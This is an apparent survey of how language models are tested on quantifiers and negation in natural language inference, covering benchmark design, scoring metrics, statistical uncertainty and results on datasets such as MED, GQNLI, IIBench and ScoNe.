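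Testers seldom know which combinations are new to a large language model. *Lost in Inference* searched the training text of two models for sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) from the test pairs, and found almost no sign that overlap had raised the scores. The researchers had trained both models themselves, but testers of commercial models usually cannot search the training text, so writing new pairs is safer than reusing published ones.

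The last step is a hypothesis-only check. The tester trains a classifier on some of the hypotheses, tests it on others, and compares its score with the score from always guessing the most common label. If the set is too small for this, the tester can replace every premise with an irrelevant sentence and see whether the model answers "neutral". In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) put "Right adjoints preserve limits" in front of all 279 of their hypotheses about mathematics. Four large language models answered "neutral" at least 96% of the time. This is good evidence that those models took the premise into account, but the dataset may still contain clues that a model trained on it could learn.

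### Scoring four shortcuts on eight pairs

Two of the original eight pairs about Ann are entailments, four are neutral and two are contradictions. They are useful for comparing scores because several simple rules do equally well on them.

Recall is the share of pairs with a given gold label that a system labels correctly. Averaging the recall of the three labels gives each label the same weight, however many pairs it has. The last column counts the hypotheses for which a rule gets both pairs right.

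| Rule | Correct | Recall: entailment | Recall: neutral | Recall: contradiction | Average recall | Hypotheses fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "neutral". | 4 of 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 0 of 4 |
| Answer "contradiction" if only one sentence has "not". Otherwise treat every position as upward. | 4 of 8 | 50% | 25% | 100% | 58% | 1 of 4 |
| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is "Ann is moving" or "Ann is not dancing", and "contradiction" otherwise. | 4 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 0 of 4 |
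| Answer "entailment" if the premise is "Ann is dancing" or "Ann is not moving", and "neutral" otherwise. | 6 of 8 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 2 of 4 |

No hypothesis-only rule can get more than 4 of the 8 right, because each hypothesis appears twice with different labels and the rule must give the same answer both times. "Always neutral" and the polarity rule both get 4, but their average recall differs. It is 33% for "always neutral", the same as guessing, and 58% for the polarity rule, which gets both contradictions and one of the entailments right.

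But average recall can also be misleading. A rule that ignores the premise scores 67%, because it finds all the entailments and contradictions and misses only the neutral pairs. The set therefore needs the four extra pairs, which lower that rule's average recall to 33%. The polarity rule gets 6 of the 12 pairs right, assuming it answers "neutral" when both sentences are affirmative but neither term includes the other.

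It is better to report the recall of each label as well as the average, because the average can hide a weakness on one label. On the mathematical pairs of de Paiva and colleagues, which have equal numbers of each label, Llama 3 scored 80% overall. It recognised 97% of the contradictions and 95% of the entailments but only 48% of the neutral pairs, and it mislabelled most of the others as contradictions. A stricter score counts a hypothesis as correct only if every pair containing it is labelled correctly. On the eight pairs, always answering "neutral" scores zero by this measure, as does any other rule that uses only the hypothesis.

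### Putting the questions to a language model

The prompt has to define the labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tells the model that an entailed hypothesis is "definitely true given the premise", while *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses "most likely true". "Definitely" means strict entailment, which a test of quantifiers normally needs, and "most likely" means what a typical reader would infer.

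The words or letters used for the labels can also affect the answers. A model may favour option A, or may be more likely to answer "maybe" than "neutral". *In the Eye of the Beholder* randomly assigns the letters A, B and C to the labels for each pair, so a preference for one letter cannot consistently favour one label. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) tests reversed words, with "no" standing for "yes", and arbitrary ones such as "cat" and "dog". It uses "unclear" for neutral because that word worked better in early trials than "maybe" or "possibly". Choosing the words before the main test, on separate pairs, keeps the choice from inflating the score.

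Testers commonly either score the reply a model writes or compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it writes anything. *Lost in Inference* used probabilities, which suit models that have not been trained to follow instructions and may not write a usable reply. Those models did poorly without solved examples and much better with even one. For models trained to follow instructions, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first word often disagree with the written reply and depend more on the format of the prompt, so the written reply is the better basis for scoring them. Probabilities can still show that negation had a partial effect. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), models sometimes completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but they usually favoured such wrong answers less strongly than when the sentence had no negation.

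Unusable replies need their own category. De Paiva and colleagues' program counted a reply as neutral if it found neither an entailment nor a contradiction label. Under that rule, a model whose replies don't follow the required format gets credit on every neutral pair.

Comparing a model's answers with and without step-by-step reasoning can show whether it needs intermediate steps, but only if the direct answers contain no reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the first words for the model and cutting it off soon afterwards. The most accurate model gained 2.7 points from step-by-step reasoning when they requested a direct answer, and 16.0 points when they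 forced one. They add that users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so a tester may not be able to get a true direct answer from the newest systems.

Accuracy may also improve for reasons unrelated to inference. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) tested nine models on NLI pairs from contracts. Step-by-step prompting raised one model's accuracy by 44 points, largely because its direct answers had often been unreadable. The prompting did not help models that were already doing well, and it made two others worse.

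### Consistency across related pairs

Some errors can be detected without gold labels, because some pairs of answers cannot both be right. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. If "Ann is dancing" entails "Ann is moving", then "Ann is not moving" entails "Ann is not dancing". Every sentence also entails itself. De Paiva and colleagues found that language models got this last rule wrong in only 3 of 2,312 cases, but about a tenth of the pairs the models labelled as contradictions lost that label when the sentences were swapped.

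A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that always answers "neutral" treats contradiction symmetrically and never violates the rule about negating both sentences. The polarity rule is no more accurate on the eight pairs, but it accepts "Ann is dancing" as entailing "Ann is moving" and rejects the negated version. This inconsistency shows that it ignores how "not" reverses the direction of entailment.

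Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, checked models' consistency by splitting hypotheses into simple claims. "Two men cut grass by hand" becomes "there are two people", "the people are men" and so on. A model that labels the whole hypothesis as entailed by the premise should also label each claim as entailed. GPT-4o-mini labelled 89.8% of a sample of SNLI pairs correctly and was consistent on 84.0%. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate, at 88.5%, but more consistent, at 87.9%.

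One of their rules needs care in tests of negation. If a model labels a hypothesis as contradicting the premise, the rule requires it to label at least one of the simple claims in that hypothesis as a contradiction too. But the premise "Ann and Bo did not both sing" contradicts "Ann and Bo sang" and is neutral toward both "Ann sang" and "Bo sang". A model that labels all three pairs correctly would break the rule.

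Srikanth and Rudinger also measure how consistently a model answers items that depend on the same fact. Consistency is the probability that two answers from the same group of related items are both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of correct answers in a group, consistency is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all groups. Suppose two models each score 75% on four groups of four items. One gets three items right in every group, so its consistency is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. The other gets three groups entirely right and one entirely wrong, so its consistency is 100%. If each group tests one quantifier, the second model probably has trouble with a particular quantifier, while the first model's errors are spread across all four and need another explanation.

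### How much a score could vary by chance

A test contains only some of the pairs that its author could have written, so a model's score is an estimate. If the model gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. A score of 90% on 200 pairs has a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from about 86% to 94%. With only 50 pairs for one quantifier, the interval around the same score extends about 8 points either way.

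Uncertainty is larger when pairs are related. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 25 templates with eight pairs each, and a model that can handle a template gets all eight right. The test then has only 25 independent results, and a score of 90% is uncertain by about 12 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites a finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they allow for repeated answers to the same item. Grouping related results in this way is called clustering. It comes from statistics, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies it to language models. In a test built from minimal pairs, the template is the natural cluster.

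*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) compares NLI models with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 85% on the same 200 pairs. If only the better model is right on 14 pairs and only the weaker one on 4, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time between equally good models. If those counts are 26 and 16, the gap is still 5 points, but it would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The test also assumes independent pairs, and pairs from the same template may not be independent, so a tester who uses templates should compare the models template by template.

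## How models score on quantifiers

Since 2019, researchers have built several tests that isolate quantifiers. The scores below come from models with no special training on the patterns being tested. They range from far below chance for an early transformer to nearly perfect for one large language model, but some of the low scores depend on disputed gold labels.

### MED: upward and downward positions

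Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which has 5,382 pairs. Software parsed ordinary English sentences and marked the direction of each position, and crowd workers then made one marked phrase more specific. For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll", because "hardly ever" creates a downward position. The researchers kept the pairs on which all three judges agreed with the rule, and swapped premise and hypothesis in many of them to get changes in the other direction. This produced 4,068 pairs, and the other 1,314 came from linguistics publications and earlier test sets.

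MED has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The changed phrase is in an upward position in 1,820 pairs, a downward position in 3,270, and neither in 292. The first four models in the table are neural networks of an older design than BERT.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, upward | Accuracy, downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
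| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| Always "entailment" | none | 34.5% | 63.4% |
| Always "non-entailment" | none | 65.5% | 36.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in both columns. BERT trained on MultiNLI got 22.8% of the downward pairs right, so reversing all its answers would score 77.2%. Guessing could not produce wrong answers so reliably. The model must be using some feature of the sentences that is related to the label, but associating it with the wrong label. A preference for one label does not explain the result either, since even answering "non-entailment" every time would score 36.6%.

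BERT's scores on pairs with "and" and "or" suggest that it used a crude rule based on sentence length. Adding "and danced" to "sang" makes the phrase more specific and adding "or danced" makes it more general, but both make the sentence longer. A less likely explanation is that BERT treated every position as upward.

| Type of pair | Accuracy, upward | Accuracy, downward |
|---|---|---|
| with "and" | 94.3% | 24.5% |
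| with "or" | 4.2% | 80.4% |

BERT got only 4 of the 96 upward pairs with "or" right. A model that treated every position as upward would do better, because it would accept steps such as the one from "Every man sang" to "Every man sang or danced". All four scores fit the rule that a hypothesis follows if it leaves words out and does not follow if it adds them. This rule happens to work for "or" in downward positions, where, for example, "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold". The rule resembles the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found with HANS.

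Yanaka and colleagues also tested whether the quantifier affected BERT's answers. Of the 394 pairs that every model got wrong, 148 contained "few", a downward quantifier. When the researchers deleted "few" or replaced it with "a few", an upward quantifier, BERT's answers stayed the same. BERT had already got these pairs wrong, so the result may overstate how often quantifiers had no effect on its answers.

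Clues in the hypothesis explain little of BERT's success on upward pairs, since a version given only the hypotheses scored 34.3% on them. That version scored 18.3% on downward pairs, so such clues may have contributed to BERT's errors there. BERT also had few examples from which to learn a better rule. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the whole MultiNLI training set.

### GQNLI: numbers, proportions and "most"

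Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, first examined how well models handle the quantifiers in ordinary NLI datasets. About 10% of hypotheses contained a quantifier. BERT scored 83.3% on those pairs and 84.4% on all pairs, while RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, scored 85.5% and 87.3%. A pair can contain a quantifier without testing whether a model understands it, so these small gaps do not show that the models understood quantifiers. For instance, in most of the 27 English cases with a percentage, the same percentage appeared in both sentences.

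The researchers then built a harder test, GQNLI, with 30 premises and 300 hypotheses. They wrote 100 pairs by hand, choosing ones for which a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI gave wrong or uncertain predictions. They made the rest by changing words other than the quantifiers, such as "dogs" to "cats". One premise describes six dogs, of which three brown ones, a black one and a white one are running. The hypothesis "One dog sits" is neutral, because the sixth dog could be sitting or doing something else. To infer this, a model has to count the five running dogs among the six.

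The three labels are equally common, so guessing would score 33%. The best model, a version of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, scored 48.0%. It scored 81.5% on "some", 66.7% on "most" and 54.9% on "all", and did worst on "between", at 28.6%. "Most" occurs only 18 times and "between" only 21, so the scores for those two words are rough.

The choice of pairs in GQNLI lowers the scores. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 28.2%, but Cui and colleagues had selected pairs that were difficult for this model. Other models with similar training probably share some of its weaknesses. GQNLI therefore shows that hard cases exist, but it does not measure how often models misinterpret quantifiers in ordinary text.

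The 300 pairs are also not independent. If a model gave the same answer to all three versions of every pair, the test would have only 100 separate results, and the 95% interval around 48% would extend about 10 points either way. In practice, the answers sometimes differed between versions. One DeBERTa model correctly found a contradiction in a pair about children in red and green tops but missed it when the tops were beige and cyan, a change that would not affect a model that had worked out the proportions.

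The gold labels are also open to question. Cui and colleagues define a plain number as exact, so "three dogs run" means exactly three, though on a strict reading it means at least three. Plain numbers make up 170 of the 485 quantifiers in GQNLI, and fine-tuned models have no way to infer which meaning the labels are based on.

### SICCK: adding quantifiers to existing pairs

Akoju and colleagues labelled the SICCK dataset (Sentences Involving Complex Compositional Knowledge) with MacCartney's seven relations. Its 1,304 pairs are variations on 15 pairs from SICK. The researchers added words such as "every", "some" or "happy" to the subject, verb or object of the premise, the hypothesis or both. For example, they changed "A man is sitting in a field" to "Every man is sitting in a field".

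For scoring, the researchers reduced the seven relations to four labels: forward entailment, reverse entailment, contradiction and neutral. Ordinary NLI models cannot output "reverse entailment", so whenever a model predicted "neutral", the researchers swapped the sentences and ran the model again. If it then predicted "entailment", they counted the original prediction as reverse entailment.

| Words added | Pairs | DeBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
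|---|---|---|---|
| adjectives and adverbs | 602 | 77.4% | 71.3% |
| "universal quantifiers" | 217 | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| "existential quantifiers" | 303 | 61.1% | 59.4% |

Both models did worse with quantifiers than with adjectives and adverbs. The names of the quantifier groups are misleading. The universal group includes "never", and the existential group includes "exactly one" and "all but one", which behave differently from "some", so the 61.1% is not a score for "some". Some of the labels are also doubtful, as the turtle and fish example showed, and with only 15 original pairs, a few unusual sentences can change the scores considerably.

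A third model, based on an older system called ELMo, scored 19.9% on the whole set. Its average recall over the four labels was exactly 25%, and its average precision was a quarter of its accuracy. A system that gave every pair the same label would produce these figures, so the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to quantifiers. Akoju and colleagues instead take its low score as a sign of how much the field has progressed since ELMo.

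### IIBench: one-step inferences by large language models

Jiang and colleagues published IIBench, a benchmark of one-step inferences, in 2026. Its 5,284 items consist of 3,800 sentence transformations, 1,100 questions about how two sentences are related, and 384 syllogisms. The sentences come in four forms: "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" and "Some S are not P".

The benchmark takes many of its nouns from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as "every child is a human". Other items combine unrelated nouns or use meaningless strings. Jiang and colleagues say their main results cover only factual sentences, but their item counts for those results add up to all 4,900 items outside the syllogism task, so it is unclear how much general knowledge could have helped the models.

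The eight models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 (72 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 and 8 billion). The main results come from prompts without definitions or solved examples.

There are three transformations. Conversion swaps the subject and predicate. Obversion switches the sentence between affirmative and negative and negates the predicate, so "All dogs are mammals" becomes "No dogs are non-mammals". Contraposition swaps the subject and predicate and negates both, so "All dogs are mammals" becomes "All non-mammals are non-dogs". The model has to write the new sentence or reply that no valid one exists. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

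| Operation | Premise | Expected answer | Gemini | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Qwen (large) | Llama (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conversion | All S are P. | Some P are S. | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.0 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| conversion | No S are P. | No P are S. | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 85.6 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| conversion | Some S are P. | Some P are S. | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
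| conversion | Some S are not P. | none valid | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| obversion | All S are P. | No S are non-P. | 99.3 | 99.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| obversion | No S are P. | All S are non-P. | 100.0 | 99.0 | 81.7 | 51.0 | 79.0 | 57.3 |
| obversion | Some S are P. | Some S are not non-P. | 100.0 | 99.3 | 86.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| obversion | Some S are not P. | Some S are non-P. | 100.0 | 100.0 | 27.3 | 82.0 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
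| contraposition | All S are P. | All non-P are non-S. | 99.3 | 96.8 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| contraposition | No S are P. | none valid | 10.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| contraposition | Some S are P. | none valid | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| contraposition | Some S are not P. | Some non-P are not non-S. | 99.3 | 94.5 | 12.7 | 38.0 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| all items | | | 98.4 | 97.9 | 60.6 | 57.4 | 43.8 | 38.7 |

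The small versions of Qwen and Llama scored 18.8% and 16.4% overall. Obversion and contraposition involve negated terms, so only the conversion rows test quantifiers more or less on their own.

The other main task uses the square of opposition. Given that the premise is true, the model classifies a second sentence as true, false or undetermined. These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutrality, so the task is ordinary NLI.

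| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Gemini | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Qwen (large) | Llama (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P. | No S are P. | contradiction | 100.0 | 22.8 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| All S are P. | Some S are P. | entailment | 100.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| No S are P. | All S are P. | contradiction | 100.0 | 35.6 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
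| No S are P. | Some S are not P. | entailment | 100.0 | 28.6 | 41.6 | 18.2 | 41.6 | 83.1 |
| All S are P. | Some S are not P. | contradiction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| No S are P. | Some S are P. | contradiction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 76.4 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| Some S are P. | All S are P. | neutral | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 67.3 |
| Some S are P. | No S are P. | contradiction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
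| Some S are P. | Some S are not P. | neutral | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 73.8 |
| Some S are not P. | All S are P. | contradiction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
| Some S are not P. | No S are P. | neutral | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.1 | 96.5 | 20.0 | 48.2 |
| Some S are not P. | Some S are P. | neutral | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 83.2 | 47.4 |
| all items | | | 99.8 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |

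A system that always answered "false" would score 51% because contradictions are so common. The small Qwen model scored 71.1%. The small Llama model scored 55.6% and got every neutral item wrong.

### Whether o3 failed or used a different logic

o3 does much worse than Gemini on the square of opposition, but only in the first four rows of the table. The percentages and item counts imply that o3 made 252 errors, 251 of them in those rows. These are exactly the relations that need existential import, the assumption that some S exists. Without it, all four pairs are neutral and "undetermined" is the correct answer.

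Jiang and colleagues conclude that o3 applies unstable standards, because it does better on undetermined relations than on simple determinate ones. Their tables suggest another explanation, that o3 mostly followed modern logic. They do not print o3's answers for each relation, but they report that it tends to answer "undetermined". If all 251 errors were "undetermined" answers, o3 would score 89.5% and Gemini 66.6% with modern gold labels, which would reverse their ranking.

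Two facts count against excusing o3's answers completely. The prompt includes the instruction to assume the premise is true "in classical categorical logic", and "categorical" suggests traditional logic, which normally assumes existential import. In the transformation task, o3 also converted "All S are P" to "Some P are S" 96.8% of the time, a step that requires the same assumption.

But the prompts are not equally clear. The conversion prompt names a textbook operation, and a model that has learned the textbook rule can apply it without considering whether any S exists. The prompt for the square asks what must be true given the premise. "Classical logic" is also a common name for modern logic, and the prompt doesn't mention existence. Jiang and colleagues state their convention only in an appendix, while explaining some sample errors. *A Syllogistic Probe* and *Semiotic logical hexagon theory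 for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) discuss the assumption openly.

o3 was not consistent within the task either. It gave the traditional answer to 114 of the 365 items that need existential import. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to think step by step without showing their reasoning, o3 changed about 14% of its answers on the square, more than any other model, although its accuracy barely moved. Since it made almost no errors elsewhere, most of the changes were probably on the disputed relations. It seems to have wavered between the two logics. A tester could check this by adding "There is at least one S" to every premise and running o3 again.

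Existential import also affects how to interpret GPT-4.1's results. GPT-4.1 scored 2.0% on converting "All S are P", but most of its conversion errors were replies that no valid conversion exists, which is correct in modern logic. Qwen and Llama scored zero on the same items, but their conversion errors more often involved the wrong quantifier, such as "All P are S", which is invalid in both modern and traditional logic. A second version of the conversion prompt, which stated that "all" converts to "some", raised the average conversion accuracy of Gemini, o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude by 12.7 points. This suggests that some of the original errors came from an unstated convention.

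The choice of logic doesn't explain GPT-4.1's 14.1% on the step from "Some S are not P" to "No S are P", because the pair is neutral in either logic. The model scored 100% on the step from "Some S are P" to "All S are P". Replacing "P" with "non-P" turns that step into the one it failed, since "All S are non-P" means "No S are P". The large Qwen model scored 99.0% on the affirmative step and 20.0% on the negative one. Both models almost always labelled the step from "some" to "all" correctly in affirmative sentences but usually failed on the equivalent step in negative ones, which is a failure of systematicity.

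### Gemini's low score on contraposition

Gemini 2.5 Pro made 59 errors in 3,800 transformations, and 45 of them were on the 50 items where it had to give the contrapositive of "No S are P". The expected reply is that no valid contrapositive exists. The full version, "No non-P are non-S", is invalid. For example, no fish are mammals, but birds are both non-mammals and non-fish.

A weaker version is valid if some S exists. It takes three steps, each of which IIBench accepts elsewhere:

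1. Obversion turns "No S are P" into "All S are non-P".
2. Conversion turns "All S are non-P" into "Some non-P are S".
3. Obversion turns "Some non-P are S" into "Some non-P are not non-S".

With fish and mammals, the result means that some non-mammals are fish, which is true. Jiang and colleagues reject contraposition here because "all" has no valid conversion, but they accept the weakened conversion from "all" to "some" in the conversion task. If Gemini gave the weakened contrapositive, the benchmark marked valid answers as wrong.

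The tables don't show whether Gemini wrote the weakened form or the invalid full version, and the paper does not print its answers. Gemini did not generally avoid answering that a transformation has no valid result, since it gave that answer correctly on 96% of the contraposition items with "Some S are P" and on all the conversion items with "Some S are not P". This makes the weakened form a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require reading the 45 answers.

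### Results for newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. There appear to be no published results on a comparable quantifier test for models from the second half of 2026. Even *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (October 2026) tests no model released after April.

The closest evidence comes from *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 2,880 problems built from rules such as "all A are B". The problems require chains of 5 to 20 rules, some with "and" or "or", and many include irrelevant rules as distractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate. Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer and the rules more complicated, and the models did better when the conclusion followed than when it was false or unknown.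 The results measure how well models combine universal rules, but not whether they distinguish "all" from "some" or "most".

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions covering "probably", "might" and "must". "Probably" behaves somewhat like "most". "Ann will probably come" and "Bo will probably come" do not entail that both will probably come, just as "most dogs bark" and "most dogs bite" do not entail that most dogs do both. Each model's score is the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only 9 of the models beat chance by this measure, mostly because the others favoured one answer whatever the question. Most of the 29 were open-weight models,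 so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

IIBench does not cover "most", exact numbers or one quantifier inside another. Gemini 2.5 Pro already gets nearly all of IIBench's one-step inferences right, so a useful test of newer models would need to include these harder cases.

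## How models score on negation

Researchers have tested negation in several ways, such as adding "not" to ordinary NLI pairs or asking questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Scores vary widely, partly because of how the tests are designed.

### Adding "not" to ordinary pairs

A pair can contain a negation without testing whether a model understands it. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) examined 100 pairs with a negation from each of RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI. Removing the negation would have left the label unchanged in about 76% of the RTE cases, 48% of the SNLI cases and 52% of the MultiNLI cases. For example, if a man "with no shirt on" is performing with a baton, it follows that he is doing something with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. BERT scored 89.4% on the SNLI pairs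 with a negation and 89.9% on all SNLI pairs.

The researchers therefore took 500 pairs from each dataset and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gave 4,500 new pairs. Annotators had to label every new pair, because the original pair's label does not determine the new label.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | entailment |
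| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | neutral |
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | neutral |

In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on each original training set and tested it on both the original and the new pairs. The last column shows the score a system would get on the new pairs by always giving their most common label.

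| Dataset | BERT, original pairs | BERT, new pairs | Most common label, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.5% | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| MultiNLI | 83.0% | 60.6% | 39.3% |
| RTE | 70.0% | 65.5% | 78.9% |

Hossain and colleagues had found similar scores for SNLI and MultiNLI, and a larger drop for RTE, from 66.1% to 57.6%.

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how well BERT handled negation. The drop was smallest on RTE, but BERT still did worse there than a system that always answered "no entailment". MultiNLI was the only dataset on which BERT did better than always guessing the most common label.

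In Hossain and colleagues' SNLI results, BERT scored lowest, 32.6%, when "not" was added only to the premise. Most of those pairs are neutral, because we usually can't infer much about what people are doing from what they are not doing. Negation is rare in SNLI's training pairs and often signals a contradiction where it occurs, so BERT's training provided little basis for learning that such pairs are usually neutral.

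A few of the gold labels are also wrong. In one RTE pair, the premise is that the board of Marks & Spencer will not reconsider Philip Green's higher takeover offer, and the hypothesis is that Green is not trying to take over the company. The gold label is entailment, which Hosseini and colleagues point out is a mistake.

### Negation in part of a sentence

Adding "not" to the main verb usually negates the whole clause. NaN-NLI, the 2022 test set by Truong and colleagues that includes the sentence about three dolphins, focuses on negations with a narrower scope. It has 258 pairs built from 48 premises, most from a reference grammar of English. The table shows one premise, "I found his story not wholly convincing", and RoBERTa's answers after fine-tuning on MultiNLI and on the new MultiNLI pairs with added negation.

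| Hypothesis | Gold label | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| I did not find his story wholly convincing. | entailment | entailment |
| I found his story wholly convincing. | contradiction | contradiction |
| I found his story wholly not convincing. | contradiction | entailment |
| I did not find his story wholly not convincing. | entailment | contradiction |

RoBERTa's two errors are on pairs whose gold labels depend on an implicature, like the inference from "some" to "not all". "Not wholly convincing" suggests that the story was partly convincing, but both pairs are neutral if read literally.

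Truong and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision and recall. RoBERTa fine-tuned only on MultiNLI had an F1 of 0.86 on MultiNLI pairs that already contained a negation, 0.68 on the pairs with an added "not" and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. Its F1 on NaN-NLI's 44 neutral pairs was only 0.21. The model labelled every hypothesis correctly for just 12 of the 48 premises.

The extra fine-tuning raised the overall F1 to 0.63, and the remaining errors were concentrated in certain constructions. RoBERTa got 56% of the pairs wrong when "not" modified a quantifier, as in "not many", but made no errors on constructions such as "not on Friday but on Saturday". Narrow scope was therefore not always difficult, but combining negation with quantity caused more errors.

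*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models know which negations affect the label. It contains 1,202 sets of six premise-hypothesis pairs, with up to two negations. In the examples below, adapted from one set, the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". The scores are for all pairs of each type, including those where the hypothesis replaces a specific word with a more general one.

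| Premise | Label | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, extra training | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse. | neutral | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| The cowboy did not fear anything until he fell off a horse. | neutral | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | neutral | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | neutral | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
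| The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | entailment | 5.0% | 100.0% | 69% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the day was not a success. | entailment | 5.0% | 100.0% | 43% |

A system that ignored negation would get every pair right in the first four rows and every pair wrong in the last two. DeBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI and two other general datasets, came close to this pattern.

The extra training used Geiger and colleagues' pairs in which one noun changes, sometimes under a single "not". DeBERTa learned to reverse the direction of entailment when a negation applies to the changed noun, and mostly to ignore other negations. But it still reversed the direction when two negations applied and cancelled out, and scored 8.9%. It had not learned how two negations combine, which is a failure of systematicity. Training on ScoNe's own pairs raised all six scores to 100%, even though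 the test used different nouns.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, scored 82% overall with its best prompt, which included solved examples and asked for reasoning. That is only 15 points more than a model would score by ignoring negation. Most of InstructGPT's errors were in the last two rows. (For the last row, She et al. give 43% in their results table and 48% in their discussion.) With another prompt, the model scored exactly 50% on every type of pair. The scoring program counted any reply without "yes" as neutral, so the model probably never wrote "yes".

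### Whether larger models do better

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models were no better at labelling negated pairs and worse at completing negated sentences. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models generally handled negation better. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

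| | Truong and colleagues | Vrabcová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared by size | 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, without instruction tuning | 1.5 to 123 billion parameters, all with instruction tuning |
| Labels | two or three, depending on the dataset | true or false, with neutral pairs removed |
| Measure | accuracy on negated pairs | change in accuracy when the hypothesis is negated |
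| Languages | English | English, Czech, German and Ukrainian |

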